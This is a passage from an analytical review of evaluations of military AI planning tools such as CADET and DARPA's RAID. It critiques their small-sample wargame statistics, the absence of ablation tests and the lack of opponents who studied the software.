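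Kott and colleagues' conclusion that CADET saves time without loss of quality rests on a statistically insignificant difference in grades, which isn't enough to show that quality was equal. A difference is insignificant when chance could easily have produced it, and chance can produce quite a large difference when grades are few and widely scattered. Nine judges grading four plans each give 36 gradings, or about 18 for each method. With a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about one and a half points worse for CADET to about one point better. To show that two methods are equal for practical purposes, a team has to decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. With grades this scattered, a team would need about 270 gradings of each method to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap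 of half a point, even if the two were exactly equal.

The effect of the disguises shows how noisy the grades were. In their original styles, CADET's plans averaged 4.4 and the staffs' plans 3.9. The staffs' overall average was 4.4, so their plans must have averaged about 5 after the team tidied them up. The staffs' plans therefore scored about a point higher with corrected spelling and abbreviations, a gain five times the overall difference between CADET and the staffs. Either presentation mattered more to the judges than who wrote the plans, or a one-point gap could easily arise by chance.

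The larger omission is that nobody tested the plans in a fight against an opponent, even though the planner is supposed to reason about an enemy. The judges never complained that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, although it only appeared to anticipate the enemy's moves. On paper, preparations against an enemy who follows the rulebook look much like preparations against a clever one.

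An earlier Army experiment, from the 2000 fiscal year, linked CADET with tools for drawing the sketch, entering the statement and merging the two. In *AI on the Battlefield*, Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) report that eight officers in two groups planned one operation by hand and another with the tools, with one group starting by hand and the other with the tools. The officers changed only 10–15% of the entries in the computer's plan, and both methods led to similar estimates of casualties and duration. Rasch and colleagues don't claim statistical validity for so few trials. They say that the whole system could save time and that no component could do so alone, but they never ran the system with a part missing. They also saw no evidence that the tools made plans more predictable to an enemy, though the experiment had no enemy trying to predict them.

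### What RAID joined together

RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) ran from 2004 to 2008 under DARPA, the US military's research agency. It was meant to predict an irregular enemy's next moves during a fight in a city and recommend responses to a company commander. In *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, Kott and Ownby (2005) present RAID as an answer to the weaknesses of planners like CADET, which did not look ahead or reason about emotions or deception. RAID had a separate component for each of these three tasks.

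The look-ahead came from Linguistic Geometry, a game-search method that Boris Stilman had been developing since the 1970s. For each goal and unit, the program builds several sequences of actions by which the unit could reach the goal. It then adds the enemy's possible countermoves and the replies to them, and groups all of these into one cluster. Finally, it searches among the clusters instead of individual moves.

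In a hypothetical battle, a side with 20 teams, each with ten possible moves a minute, has 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves over half an hour. If the program instead chooses one of four clusters for each team, it has about 10¹² combinations to consider. This reduction is useful only if the clusters contain the moves that matter. The double-oracle method bounds the loss from leaving out a choice, but the published accounts of RAID's wargames give no such bound.

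Another component estimated the enemy's attitudes with a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, that connected a team's observed actions with its likely emotions and goals. Starting from these estimates, simulated copies of each team, called ghosts, played out many possible futures. The output was a label such as "demoralized" or "defend in place". In one game RAID labeled an enemy team on the commander's flank as cowardly, so the commander pressed on without reinforcing the flank, and the team never attacked.

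The third component looked for feints, decoys and hidden forces. It used the stochastic games with hidden information and the risk-sensitive estimates that McEneaney and his co-workers had developed, and it was the component that brought ideas from robust control into the system. It was meant to estimate where unseen enemies were so that the game search could plan against them.

### The 2005 wargames

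*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. The same commander played each mission twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with four experienced staff officers, in varying order. Five trained wargamers controlled the enemy's 20 teams of three fighters against 18 teams of four soldiers and five armoured vehicles. They weren't told whether they faced RAID or the staff, and said afterwards that they couldn't tell. The score combined progress with the mission, casualties on both sides and damage to bystanders and property.

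These are good precautions, and pairing the games removes much of the variation between missions and commanders. Kott and Ownby give the scores from the first experiment, in April 2005:

| Pair | Score with RAID | Score with a staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.91 | 69.76 | +2.15 |
| 2 | 78.34 | 75.07 | +3.27 |
| 3 | 84.66 | 86.81 | −2.15 |
| 4 | 74.22 | 78.11 | −3.89 |
| 5 | 83.04 | 73.35 | +9.69 |
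| 6 | 80.25 | 81.41 | −1.16 |
| 7 | 94.83 | 82.93 | +11.90 |
| 8 | 89.31 | 85.92 | +3.39 |
| 9 | 81.09 | 79.30 | +1.79 |

RAID did better in six of the nine pairs, and its average lead over all nine was 2.8 points. Most of that lead came from pairs 5 and 7, and over the other seven it averaged half a point. In the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 and the staff 72.3 over nine pairs. RAID was ahead in five of them, or 11 of 18 across both experiments.

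Ownby and Kott give the statistical significance of the second result as 81%, which means that if RAID were no better than the staff, a lead at least this large would still turn up about 19% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be 5% or less. In the first experiment it was 7.4%. If one counts only wins, it is about 24%, the chance of getting 11 or more heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. A test that combines the two experiments, uses the size of the leads and looks only for results in RAID's favour gives about 5%. The evidence that RAID beat the staff is therefore suggestive, and somewhat stronger than either experiment alone provides. The team also threw out a few pairs because something had contaminated the comparison, which may have been right but adds a little doubt.

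RAID was clearly better at predicting movements than the staff, whose predictions of enemy positions were on average twice as far off. RAID and the staff identified mostly the same demoralized teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes earlier. However, the enemy players had been assigned those emotions to act out, and real fighters may show fear less clearly. The enemy attempted nine feints, of which RAID detected four and the staff three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that this difference is too small to mean anything. They also don't give the number of false alarms, which matters because a program that called every movement a feint would have detected all nine.

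Both sides knew the position and strength of every unit throughout. The deception component could therefore look only for feints and had no concealed forces to pass on to the game search, so the experiments hardly used the link between the two, which is the most interesting connection in the system.

Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. This rule ensured that the scores reflected RAID's advice, but the results don't show how commanders who were free to ignore it would have done. Ownby and Kott mention no such rule for the staff's advice. If commanders sometimes overruled the staff and did worse as a result, part of RAID's lead came from the rule.

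### Wargames with hidden forces

In later wargames, the commander learned the positions of only about a fifth to a quarter of the enemy at the start and had to infer the rest from sightings and gunfire. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) compares RAID's running estimates of enemy positions with those of human staffs. Of RAID's estimates, 60% were within 76 metres of the true position, while 60% of the staffs' were within 115 metres. About 34% of RAID's estimates were within 50 metres, compared with about 10% of the staffs'.

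To measure the error of an estimate, the team drew a circle around every estimated position and enlarged all the circles together until they contained half of the real positions. The error was the radius at that point. An estimate that places two of four enemy teams within 30 metres of their real positions and misses the other two by half a kilometre therefore has an error of 30 metres, although the two it missed could ambush the commander's force. Kott and Milks acknowledge that the measure covers only the better half of an estimate, and that requiring 60% instead of half could lead to quite different conclusions. The software also recorded RAID's estimates every minute, while the staffs entered theirs about every 15 minutes, so some of the staffs' estimates may have been out of date rather than badly reasoned.

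Kott and Milks defend the use of a human staff as the benchmark. An error measured against the truth depends on how well the enemy hides, but if staff and software face the same enemy, the difference between their errors should stay about the same. This assumes that a better deceiver fools both about equally, which would be false if an enemy who had studied RAID found tricks that work on the software and not on people. The enemy players never knew when they were facing RAID, which made the comparison fair but kept them from looking for such tricks, so the experiment couldn't measure how exploitable RAID was.

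Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, report that the staffs often fixed on a pattern they had seen before and discounted evidence against it. The more the staff members consulted one another, the worse their estimates tended to be. After the 2005 games, staff and players said that RAID kept track of every team and wasn't distracted by single events. This suggests that much of RAID's advantage over the staffs came from tracking the teams consistently and not overreacting to single events. A simple program that tracked every sighting and moved each team towards the nearest objective might have achieved a good part of that advantage without game theory. Better estimates were correlated with better battle scores, but an easy mission could have improved both.

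### How to test a combination

None of RAID's published wargames compared the full system with a version that lacked one of its components, so they can't show that combining the methods caused the gain. Measurements in the programme's second phase were supposed to explain why RAID did better, but the later accounts don't attribute the gain to any particular component. Kott and Ownby mention preliminary results in which risk-sensitive estimates beat ordinary statistical ones, but these results concern only one component, and they give no figures.

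To show whether the combination improves results, a test could run the full system, the system without each component in turn, and a plain tracking program, all on the same missions. Testing whether the components help one another would require every combination, or eight versions for three components. If the case for combining is right, the deception component should add more when the game search can use its estimates than when the component only sends alerts to the commander.

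Human wargames are a slow way to do this. The score differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 5 points in the first 2005 experiment and apparently about 10 in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points at the 5% significance level, the team would have needed about 20 pairs in the first experiment and 70 in the second, instead of nine. Seventy pairs of two-hour games take 280 hours. Removing one component might change the score by only a point, and detecting that would take 170 to 620 pairs. It would be better to compare the versions over thousands of games against simulated enemies, then use human players to check the few comparisons that matter most.

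The enemy should also get to study the finished system. For a fixed program, this means letting players or a learning algorithm practise against it without a time limit and recording the program's worst result. Li and Huang did something similar when they tested their poker program against a deceiver. As with *Obscuro*, an average score against people who haven't studied the program can't replace such a test.

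### Later use

Work on the game search continued after the rest of RAID ended. In November 2007 Stilman's company won a two-year Army contract to link it to FBCB2, the Army's battle-command system for units of brigade size and below, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program* (2007). Kott and Milks describe Army trials with real soldiers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, in which a company commander used RAID from a vehicle, and mention plans to build it into an experimental version of the Army's intelligence system. Such trials show that the software can run in the field and that officers will use it, but they give little evidence of whether its predictions help.

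The best-documented later trial has the same limitation. *Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2015) reports on four training missions at Fort Dix, New Jersey, with LG-RAID, a version of RAID built around Linguistic Geometry. The software ran without crashing, though radio failures sometimes cut soldiers off from its updates. Eleven soldiers rated it between 3.8 and 4.3 out of 5 in questionnaires. There was no comparison group, and two of the paper's authors worked for the company that made the software. The score for preventing tactical surprise came from a question about whether the estimated threat's location was easy to understand, so it did not measure whether soldiers were surprised. Stevens and colleagues planned to measure performance more objectively in the next exercise.

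A Navy contract that ran from 2017 to 2020 was meant to combine LG-RAID with hypergames, in which players may misunderstand the game they are in. inknowvation's *RAID Technology Innovative Research, Predictive and Causal Modeling for NAVSEA*, a record of the award, gives the aim as better mission planning and better matching of weapons to targets, but contains no test results.

Recent military tests have concentrated on general AI tools. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on a US Air Force experiment that compared six AI tools with human planners at generating courses of action, which is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. None of the tools was ready for operational use. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 review by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, covers the limits of such tools and how commanders can reduce the risks.

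Of the 2025 and 2026 work described in the earlier sections, Outland and Arya's satellite simulation comes closest to a controlled test of combined methods. It ran a game solver with and without the protective tube, but no opponent practised against the finished system. None of the other work from those two years tests all three methods together against such an opponent and then removes them one at a time.
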